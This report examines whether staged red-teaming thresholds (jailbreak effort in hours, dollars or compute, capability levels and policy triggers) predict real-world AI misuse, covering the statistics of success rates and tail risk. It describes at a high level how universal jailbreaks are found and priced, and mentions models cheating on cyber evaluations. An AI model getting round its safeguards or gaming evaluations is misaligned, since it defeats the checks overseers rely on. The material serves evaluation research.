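# Do Staged Capability Elicitation Thresholds Predict the Severity of Real-World AI Misuse?

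## What the thresholds are and what they would have to predict

Staged elicitation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities. Testers, or red teamers, pose as people who want help with something harmful, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a network. They start with plain requests, then apply more time, more skill or better tools in steps, and record the step at which the model gives dangerous help. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, governments run them too, and both rely on the results when deciding how much protection a model needs. They assume that a model that gives dangerous help only at a later step, or that can do less, will also lead to less harm outside the test.

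The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in this case requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes and an already public weakness to jailbreak the earlier model, but over seven hours and a new attack to jailbreak the later one. The Institute estimates that the later model took about 40 times as much effort.

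The extra time needed to attack the seven-hour model probably prevents some harm, since some people give up after an hour. But both attacks eventually worked about equally well. The Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could follow them. If the ten-minute model gives wrong answers, or hardly anyone uses it, it could easily be the less harmful of the two.

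### Three meanings of "threshold"

Part of the trouble is that people use one word for three different things.

The ten minutes and the seven hours are safeguard thresholds. A safeguard threshold is the effort, measured in time, queries or cost, that it takes testers to reliably get answers the model is meant to refuse.

A capability threshold is the hardest dangerous task a model completes when it doesn't refuse and testers have tried seriously to elicit its ability. The Institute, for example, sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a human would need to do them. In late 2023, the best models could rarely do apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. In 2025, the Institute tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years.

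A policy threshold is a capability level, written into a developer's safety framework, that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company must introduce stricter protections. OpenAI's framework has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model at that level, explains that such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction.

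A model can be high on one of these and low on another. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the clearest example because, according to the company, they are the same base model in two configurations. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Fable comes with classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos runs without some of these safeguards. The underlying ability is equal, but a person seeking a dangerous answer presumably has much more to get past in Fable. The split is starker in models whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques easily remove these models' trained refusals, so a very able one can have a safeguard threshold close to zero.

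The Institute also compared many models' scores on a standard benchmark of general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous ability, but it fits the Institute's view that safeguards are strong mostly where a company has put effort into them.

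Policy thresholds diverge from both measurements because companies word them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy texts. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold, High, depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm at a severe scale. The two describe roughly the same danger, but a model can meet OpenAI's wording without meeting Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so no test score could cross one. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and by August OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such revisions can change whether a model meets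 a threshold even when the model stays the same.

### How bad, how often, and how exactly

"Less harm" is ambiguous too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard division of risk into likelihood and severity. For misuse, likelihood is how often misuse succeeds in a stated period, and severity is how much harm one successful act does.

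Policy thresholds mostly describe severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of these frameworks, gives OpenAI no credit for quantitative probabilities, although OpenAI's text mentions biological threats that could cause millions of deaths.

 The severity is there in vivid terms, and the chance of it is missing.

Safeguard thresholds affect the likelihood of misuse more than its severity, and they can even raise the average severity. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people get past a model's safeguards in one year and do damage. Ninety-five are amateurs who cause $1,000 of damage each, and five are professionals who cause $100,000 each. The total is $595,000, or $5,950 per act. The company then strengthens its safeguards, and all the amateurs give up but the professionals continue. Misuse becomes 95% rarer and total damage falls by 16%,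 to $500,000, but the average act is now almost seventeen times as severe. Someone who looked only at the remaining incidents might conclude that the stronger safeguards had made things worse.

Capability thresholds measure difficulty, which is separate from damage, although they seem closer to severity because a model that can do harder things can presumably help with worse things. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder up to it. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it is. The actor matters as much as the model, because a state laboratory already has most of the resources it needs, unlike a novice.

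How exact the prediction has to be depends on its use. A test might rank models correctly, with higher safeguard thresholds corresponding to less misuse, but give the wrong amount of misuse for every model. A ranking is enough for a company choosing which of two safeguards to ship, but a company that has promised to keep expected harm below a fixed level needs an accurate estimate of the amount.

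Requiring forty times the effort does not necessarily cut the harm to one fortieth. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) counts something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Seven hours is less than a tenth of the roughly 80 hours in two working weeks, so it may well not deter someone that committed. But the seven hours were an expert's, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Depending on how much longer, the stronger safeguards could stop nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

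### What it would take to call the threshold a predictor

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the outcome it is used as a proxy for. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks go on to get better degrees.

This differs from construct validity, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains as showing that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Hours of expert effort could be an excellent measure of how well a model's safeguards resist experts and still predict very little about harm, if harm depends mainly on other things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists getting from measured capabilities to real-world outcomes among the field's unsolved problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in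 the real world. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the useful question is which propositions an evaluation establishes. The Institute's comparison still establishes that an expert needed far longer to get past one model's safeguards than another's.

To show predictive validity, someone would have to record the thresholds of many models before release, then count the successful misuse of each over the same period and with the same diligence, adjusting for how many people use each model. If models with higher safeguard thresholds had fewer cases, the thresholds would rank models correctly. If forecasts made in advance also came close to the counts, the thresholds would predict the amount of misuse as well. They would also have to do better than a simple guess, such as that people misuse the most popular model most. Two models are too few to show whether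 the thresholds predict misuse, and because the Institute does not name its two, outsiders cannot look up what happened to them.

### From a threshold to harm

Between the test result and the damage lies a chain of events, all of which have to happen:

1. Someone exists who wants to do a particular kind of harm.
2. That person decides to try, with an AI model as part of the plan.
3. The person gets access to the dangerous ability, past refusals, filters and account bans.
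4. The model gives help that is correct and that this person can use.
5. The attempt succeeds.
6. The success does damage, a little or a lot.

Put into numbers, this becomes roughly attempts times chance of success times damage per success, which is the form that Anterola and colleagues use.

A safeguard test measures part of access. The main test in the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose adds time to the red teamers' score instead of banning their accounts, and a separate team works out how much delay a ban would cause. A capability test measures part of the usable help, because it shows whether the model can produce a correct answer or complete a task.

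Whether the model's help is useful to the person who asked is a separate question of uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. An answer that anyone can find in a textbook gives no uplift, however alarming it looks in a transcript. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety research should shift its focus from whether a model ever emits dangerous content to whether it meaningfully increases the harmful actions users can perform, and notes that current evaluations rarely measure this.

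The test doesn't cover the remaining links. Red teamers are paid to try, so their number and persistence are not evidence of how many malicious people there are. They also stop before anyone gets hurt, so nobody learns whether the attempt would have worked. Even with a model's help, a person may lack something else they need. CSIS gives the examples of a model writing propaganda for someone who has no audience, or explaining uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges.

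The decision to try is the one link that a safeguard threshold might affect in a way the test does not measure, because people who expect weeks of frustration may never start. Clymer and colleagues build their argument on this. They estimate how much time novices would be willing to spend, then compare it with the time the safeguards add. That estimate comes from expert judgement rather than from the red team.

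### Why developers need the inference to hold

These worries matter in practice because companies use the tests both to find bugs and in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes the company has introduced as it slows its releases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case as part of Google DeepMind's approach. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause harm. In a "red teamed" case, the developer concedes that the model has the capability and argues that the safeguards are good enough.

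Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two premises that arguments from inability often depend on in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in tests likely cannot cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see precursor abilities, which are weaker or partial versions of a dangerous skill, before the skill itself appears.

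The main objection to the premise about untested harm is that a test can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, the testers may have asked badly. Barnett and Thiergart point to a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The gap is sometimes smaller. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the setup around a leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. But a tester who sees only the low score can't tell how large the gap is.

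For misuse there is a decent reply, which Barnett and Thiergart largely grant. Testers only have to find more than attackers will, not the model's true limit, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. There is some sign that a company can get ahead of at least ordinary attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks as completed, in October 2026, the goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns ways around safeguards, not hidden capabilities. The reply fails where attackers have the model's weights, and it is less certain against states, whose abilities outsiders can hardly assess.

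The precursor premise holds only if the gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability is wider than the interval between tests. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart allow that some abilities predictably come in order. For example, a model will likely write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But they object that nobody can guarantee such an order in general. If a third factor produces both the precursor and the dangerous ability, the two may appear together. Anthropic faced a related problem in its first year under its policy. It admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the safety buffer it had promised, and that it had relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving smoothly.

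However, a sudden jump in capability matters less for misuse than it may seem. A developer that tests the finished model thoroughly before release can still catch the new skill and hold the model back, provided nobody steals the model first. The precursor premise is therefore mostly about having enough time to prepare, and preventing misuse depends more on the quality of the tests.

By 2026 the inability argument was weakening in at least one domain. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Those tests were also not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high, and the company called this a "zone of ambiguity". A developer in that position has to rely on its safeguards to argue that the risk is low. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can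 quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

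## How staged testing finds the point at which a model gives dangerous help

Before testing a model, testers write a set of requests in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and set a rule for what counts as success. A loose rule might accept one answer to one request. Stricter rules require a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), which ranks four leading models by the strength of their safeguards, requires an attack to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For some timings, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) required a high rate of compliance. For others, it required answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which is harder to achieve.

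Then the testers choose the stages. A simple test has four: a plain request, techniques that are already public, repeated attempts by an expert who learns from each refusal, and attempts by an expert with purpose-built software. AISI found that some models answer certain malicious requests directly, so the threshold for those requests is the first stage.

Finally, the testers set a budget in hours, queries, dollars or computing power. They work up through the stages and, when an attack first meets the success rule, record the stage and how much of the budget they have used. For a model with its safeguards on, that record is the safeguard threshold.

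Sometimes a team runs out of time before it finds a model's threshold. Suppose it allows 20 hours per model, and gets past model A's safeguards after three hours but fails to get past model B's in the full 20. The correct entry for model B is "more than 20 hours" rather than "20 hours" or "secure", because an attack might have worked in hour 21. Statisticians call such a result censored, meaning that it gives only a lower bound on the threshold.

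The leaderboard gives only a minimum cost for breaking the most resistant models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated that developing a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000. By these estimates, Fable and Sol are each at least 240 times as expensive to break as Grok, but the test can't determine whether the true factor is 300 or 30,000, or which of the two models is more resistant.

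A recorded success sets only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires. If one expert gets through in seven hours, a better or luckier one might need four. FAR.AI's headline prices are based on a low-effort attacker, and it reports that attackers with real expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

### Ten minutes, seven hours and everything in between

AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour timings come from different stages of testing, because the first attack was already public and the expert had to invent the second. The fortyfold gap therefore partly reflects the difference between looking up an attack and discovering one. If someone had published a working attack on the later system the day before the test, AISI might have recorded minutes there too, so a safeguard threshold depends on which attacks are public at the time of testing.

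The improvement is still real. Stopping public attacks is a large part of what safeguards are for, and AISI links the progress to new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

The gaps within a single model can be almost as wide. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's attacks at AISI, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference. He also reports that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others took five hours, though he calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

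A model therefore has a separate safeguard threshold for each category of request, so a good result for biology is poor evidence about fraud. AISI gives two reasons why the thresholds differ. Companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for one subject only, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without getting in the way of ordinary users.

Access to a model's weights can matter just as much. AISI finds that attack times fall to roughly those of the less well defended closed models when anyone can download the weights. The developer also can't fix the weakness later in copies it no longer hosts. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

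General ability matters much less. In the data behind the R² of 0.097, Davies sees more capable models resisting slightly better, but the difference is far smaller than the fortyfold change between the two biology tests.

These timings cover systems from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, hours of expert time reflect less of the total effort, so testers need another way to measure it.

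### Effort measured as compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In their example, one model complies immediately and another refuses nine attempts and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts and reports only whether the attack worked scores both as equally unsafe.

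Testers run many trials, and in each trial an attack gets up to λ queries to the model. The risk R(λ) is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds within λ queries. The pressure C(λ) is the average compute used per request up to the same point, including the model's own answers, any second model that helps write the attack, and the program that judges the answers. Plotting R against C as λ increases gives a risk-pressure curve.

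Two numbers summarise the curve. One is the compute needed to reach a stated success rate, for which the paper uses 50%:

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

If the attack never gets that far, the paper records this number as infinity. This is another censored result, since with a limit of ten queries "infinity" means "not within ten queries". The other number, average efficiency, is the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute, and it can separate attacks that both score infinity. Against one model, two attacks both failed to reach 50%, but one gained seven times as much risk per unit of compute as the other.

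Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack, ranging from low to high compute, on ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. On a model that had received no safety training, every attack succeeded every time within ten queries, so success rates did not distinguish the attacks. But the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate ranged from 9.2 trillion operations for the least demanding attack to 59.3 trillion for the most demanding.

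In one model family, going from half a billion to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for the most demanding attack twentyfold, but only 2.8-fold for the least demanding one. The least demanding attack still succeeded 94% of the time on the larger model. An attacker who can choose will presumably use that one, so the twentyfold increase matters little in practice.

Which of two models is safer can depend on the attack and on how much compute the attacker uses. Extra safety training made one 4-billion-parameter model harder to break with two of three attacks, raising the compute required from 21 to 25 trillion operations for one and from 31 to 45 trillion for the other. With the third attack, the safety-trained version reached 50% risk and the original never did. Under one attack, the original model resisted better than the safety-trained version when the attacker used little compute,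 but worse when the attacker used a lot.

The same safety-trained model also took about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk on harassment requests, the highest category, as on cybercrime requests, the lowest. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data cover some harms much more thoroughly than others. The fivefold figure comes from one small model under one kind of attack, so it shows that such gaps exist but is not an estimate of their size in the models most people use.

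There are bigger reasons not to apply these numbers to leading commercial systems. The tests allowed only ten queries, an automated judge decided every success, and none of the attacks adapted to the particular defence. Measuring effort in compute also leaves out expert thinking, which was the scarcest resource in AISI's seven-hour test. And the curves count every success equally, whether the model wrote an insult or something far worse. Ehghaghi and colleagues name weighting by severity as future work. Until someone does it, a steep curve shows that attacks succeed with little compute, but not how much damage follows.

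### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

Many tests report only an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a disallowed answer, and no threshold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate often can't support the comparisons people make with it. They liken the mistake to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

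Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The 31% attack got a single answer per request. The 89% attack got 392 answers per request, and a program picked out the most promising one. Suppose the elicitation probability, the chance that one given prompt works when sampled once, is just 1%. The chance of at least one success in 392 tries is then

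1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Repeating a prompt that almost always fails can make at least one success almost certain, without any improvement in the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests at a high randomness setting, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but most of the elaborate attacks did much worse than 83%.

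The choice of requests can also distort the results. Those 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, and some models complied with about half of them on the first attempt. That doesn't necessarily mean the models were unsafe, because some of the requests weren't clear violations. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless.

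Even with identical requests and identical budgets, an imperfect judge can create a difference out of nothing. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two equally safe systems can get different scores from a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Suppose the true success rate is 50% for each system. If the judge recognises 76% of real successes on system A and miscounts 16% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. If it recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on system B, the measured rate is 60%. System B looks less safe only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on it.

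This example is hypothetical, but *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. The study applied eight scoring methods to the same answers from two older Llama models. On Llama-3's 520 answers, one method gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The first method made Llama-3 look safer than Llama-2, and the second made it look more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

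The method that gave the low success rate missed many of the fake news stories and fake reviews that the model had written. The method that gave the high rate counted refusals as successful attacks, mostly on requests about bombs and weapons, because it checked only the response and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the pass mark. With one judge that graded answers from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% with a pass mark of 3 and 1.3% with a pass mark of 5.

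Researchers should at least say which rule they are using, but 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave no definition of harm. Five developed their own, and most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left the definition to the scoring program.

Success rates are still useful, because very large differences seem to survive a change of scoring method. Wan and colleagues also compared two attacks of very different strength, and the same one scored higher under all eight methods, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Ehghaghi and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models from two different sets of requests, though they used the same attacks and the same judge for both. Differences of a few points may not survive a change of method, even before allowing for the wide error margins of small tests, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats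 as a separate problem.

Thresholds avoid some of these difficulties, because they at least put the effort on the record. But they are hardly easier to line up with one another:

| Test | Unit of effort | What counts as success | Entry when no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hours of expert work | One technique gets a high rate of compliance in a category | Not needed so far, because every system fell |
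| FAR.AI | Dollars | One technique works on more than three quarters of a domain | More than $14,000 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Floating-point operations | Half of the trials succeed within ten queries | Infinity |

At a hypothetical $200 an hour, AISI's seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. But a skilled person and an automated toolkit search in different ways, and the person might need only an afternoon to break a model that resists the toolkit until $14,000 has been spent. The tenfold difference in cost therefore doesn't show that Fable and Sol are ten times as hard to break as AISI's later system.

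### Capability thresholds: helping the model instead of getting past it

Refusals interfere with measuring a capability threshold, because a model that declines a hacking task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. Testers therefore remove the refusals and focus on helping the model succeed. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this work elicitation. It ranges from careful prompts to giving the model outside tools.

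Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and this raised the model's score on cyber tasks. With AISI's best scaffold, the model solved 25% of the tasks using about 13% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) that it needed with the unimproved scaffold. A tester whose token limit fell between those two amounts would have seen the model reach 25% only with the better scaffold.

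The benefit of scaffolds seems to vary over time. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of software engineering problems by almost 40%. That gain has since shrunk, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the problems have become too easy to show the difference.

The compute budget can also distort a test's result. In 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* objected that a single score doesn't show how much compute the agent could use before the test stopped it. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and a series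 of tests at one fixed budget will make progress look slower than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, likewise concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

A failed capability test is thus also a censored result, because the model might be unable to do the task or the testers might have stopped spending too soon. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, sensibly suggests reporting the score alone if more spending barely changes it, and using a measure that takes spending into account if the score keeps rising.

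A test can also be too easy to find a model's limit. In May 2026 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which would take a human up to 12 hours, so the test could show only that their limits lay beyond those tasks. These limits also rise quickly. The Trends Report of December 2025 describes models struggling with the early steps of a simulated network attack, but by the end of April 2026 AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish.

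Most of these errors make a model look less able than it is. AISI acknowledges that this happens in its own tests, because it often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't give them as much compute as they could use, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the purpose. Cheating can make a model look more able than it is, since a model that exploits the test may pass without using the skill being measured. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

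### What the number is a property of

A threshold depends on the model, the safeguards, the tester, the budget and the scoring rule, although people naturally talk about it as a property of the model alone. In AISI's longer result, an expert starting from what was public at the time needed over seven hours to find a technique that made one system, with the safeguards it had during the test, comply with a high share of a set of biological misuse requests.

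The system that the expert attacked may differ slightly from the product that people later misuse. AISI sometimes tests models before release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version, and companies update models afterwards.

Someone planning real harm will also change most of the other test conditions. That person chooses the requests, has a different level of skill, gives up at a different point, and cares whether the answer works rather than whether a judge marks it as compliant. To predict misuse, a threshold would have to hold despite all these changes.

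FAR.AI's ranking of the models may hold up better with other attackers than its dollar figures. FAR.AI attacked all four models with the same tools under the same conditions, so the huge gap between Grok and Fable must come mainly from the models and their safeguards, and it would be surprising if a different attacker found Fable the easier target. The $58 figure, however, assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI says it measures how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Attackers will spend more if they have to build the tools first, and nothing if they find a working attack online.

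## What a test result says about use at scale and about harder tasks

A red team sends a model a few hundred requests, or at most a few hundred thousand. After release, people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. A test is therefore a small sample of what a model will do, and it can easily miss rare events.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers send it 520 such requests, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts called AdvBench. Each request has a 99.9% chance of producing nothing bad, so the chance of a completely clean result is

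0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594

A model with this flaw passes the test 59.4% of the time. The calculation comes from Kaur's July 2026 preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which works out what testers may conclude when they find nothing. The rarer the harmful answer, the less a clean result is worth:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 requests find nothing | Requests needed to cut that chance below 5% |
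|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If 520 test requests produce no harmful responses, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such responses is no higher than about 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, 520 requests would produce none only 5% of the time. Whether this limit is reassuring depends on the harm, since a company could live with insults at that rate but hardly with usable advice on pathogens.

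How far a result should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 and an acceptable model does so half as often, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean answers is 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls from 50% to 7%. At these higher rates, a result with exactly one harmful answer among the 520 would still favor the acceptable model, because a dangerous one would give about five on average.

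These figures treat the requests as independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. If a test has 25 versions of each template, and answers to versions of the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 unrelated ones.

The same reasoning applies to claims that a model can't do something. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such a claim as a statistical test, in which the evaluator names a success rate that would matter and then runs enough trials to rule it out. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose a procedure that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

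Skilled red teamers don't work through a fixed list, and Kaur shows that their failure to break a model can be much stronger evidence that it is acceptable than a clean benchmark answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the team succeeds against dangerous models compared with acceptable ones. If a team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, it fails against 10% and 90% respectively, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of one ninth. If dangerous models gave a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 benchmark questions and acceptable models to 1 in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence.

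If a team breaks 90% of both the safer and the more dangerous models, its successes and failures each have a likelihood ratio of 1. AISI is close to this situation, since its experts have eventually found a way past every system they tested. Finding a jailbreak therefore can't distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one, and any evidence must come from how long the search took.

Testers can easily overstate how many trials they have run. An expert who sends 100 requests, each shaped by the previous refusal, has run one trial, because the requests aren't independent. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first person's notes. By this count, the ten-minute and seven-hour results look like one trial each.

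The team also has to measure the 90% used in these examples. To do this, it needs to run its procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and record how often the procedure brings the capability out. Without this check, a red team that finds nothing may just have a weak procedure. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate against them. The other number, the rate against acceptable models, is harder to measure because testers first need a model they know is acceptable.

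### From a few hundred queries to a hundred thousand

Small chances also add up across different queries. If each query has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 1,000 queries is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If a model gives a harmful answer to an average of one query in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% over 100,000 queries. Over a million queries, at least one is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. The risk per query is the same in both cases, and a 520-prompt test would almost certainly have missed it.

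*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers to each without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but more of them once the number of samples per request passed about 1,000. A ranking based on one answer per request may therefore be wrong for an attacker who sends the same request thousands of times, although that much repetition also gives the provider a good chance to notice.

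No company can test billions of queries before release, so it would help to forecast the result from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, presents a method for doing this. It starts from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query draws a harmful answer. A query that the model refused in the test might still succeed once in 50 tries or once in 50 million, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers estimate the probability by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.

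They then forecast several quantities for a deployment with n queries. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them, roughly the strength of the best prompt that anyone happens to send. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. This is the same compounding as above, except that the probabilities may differ. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query works reliably. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries turn up whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.

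Most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective queries, so the forecast has to get the extreme end of the distribution right. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. For a wide class of distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of only three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under it, if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at the high end:

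log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They find the slope a, which is negative, and the constant b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and since log(1/n) = −log n,

−log n = a·Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

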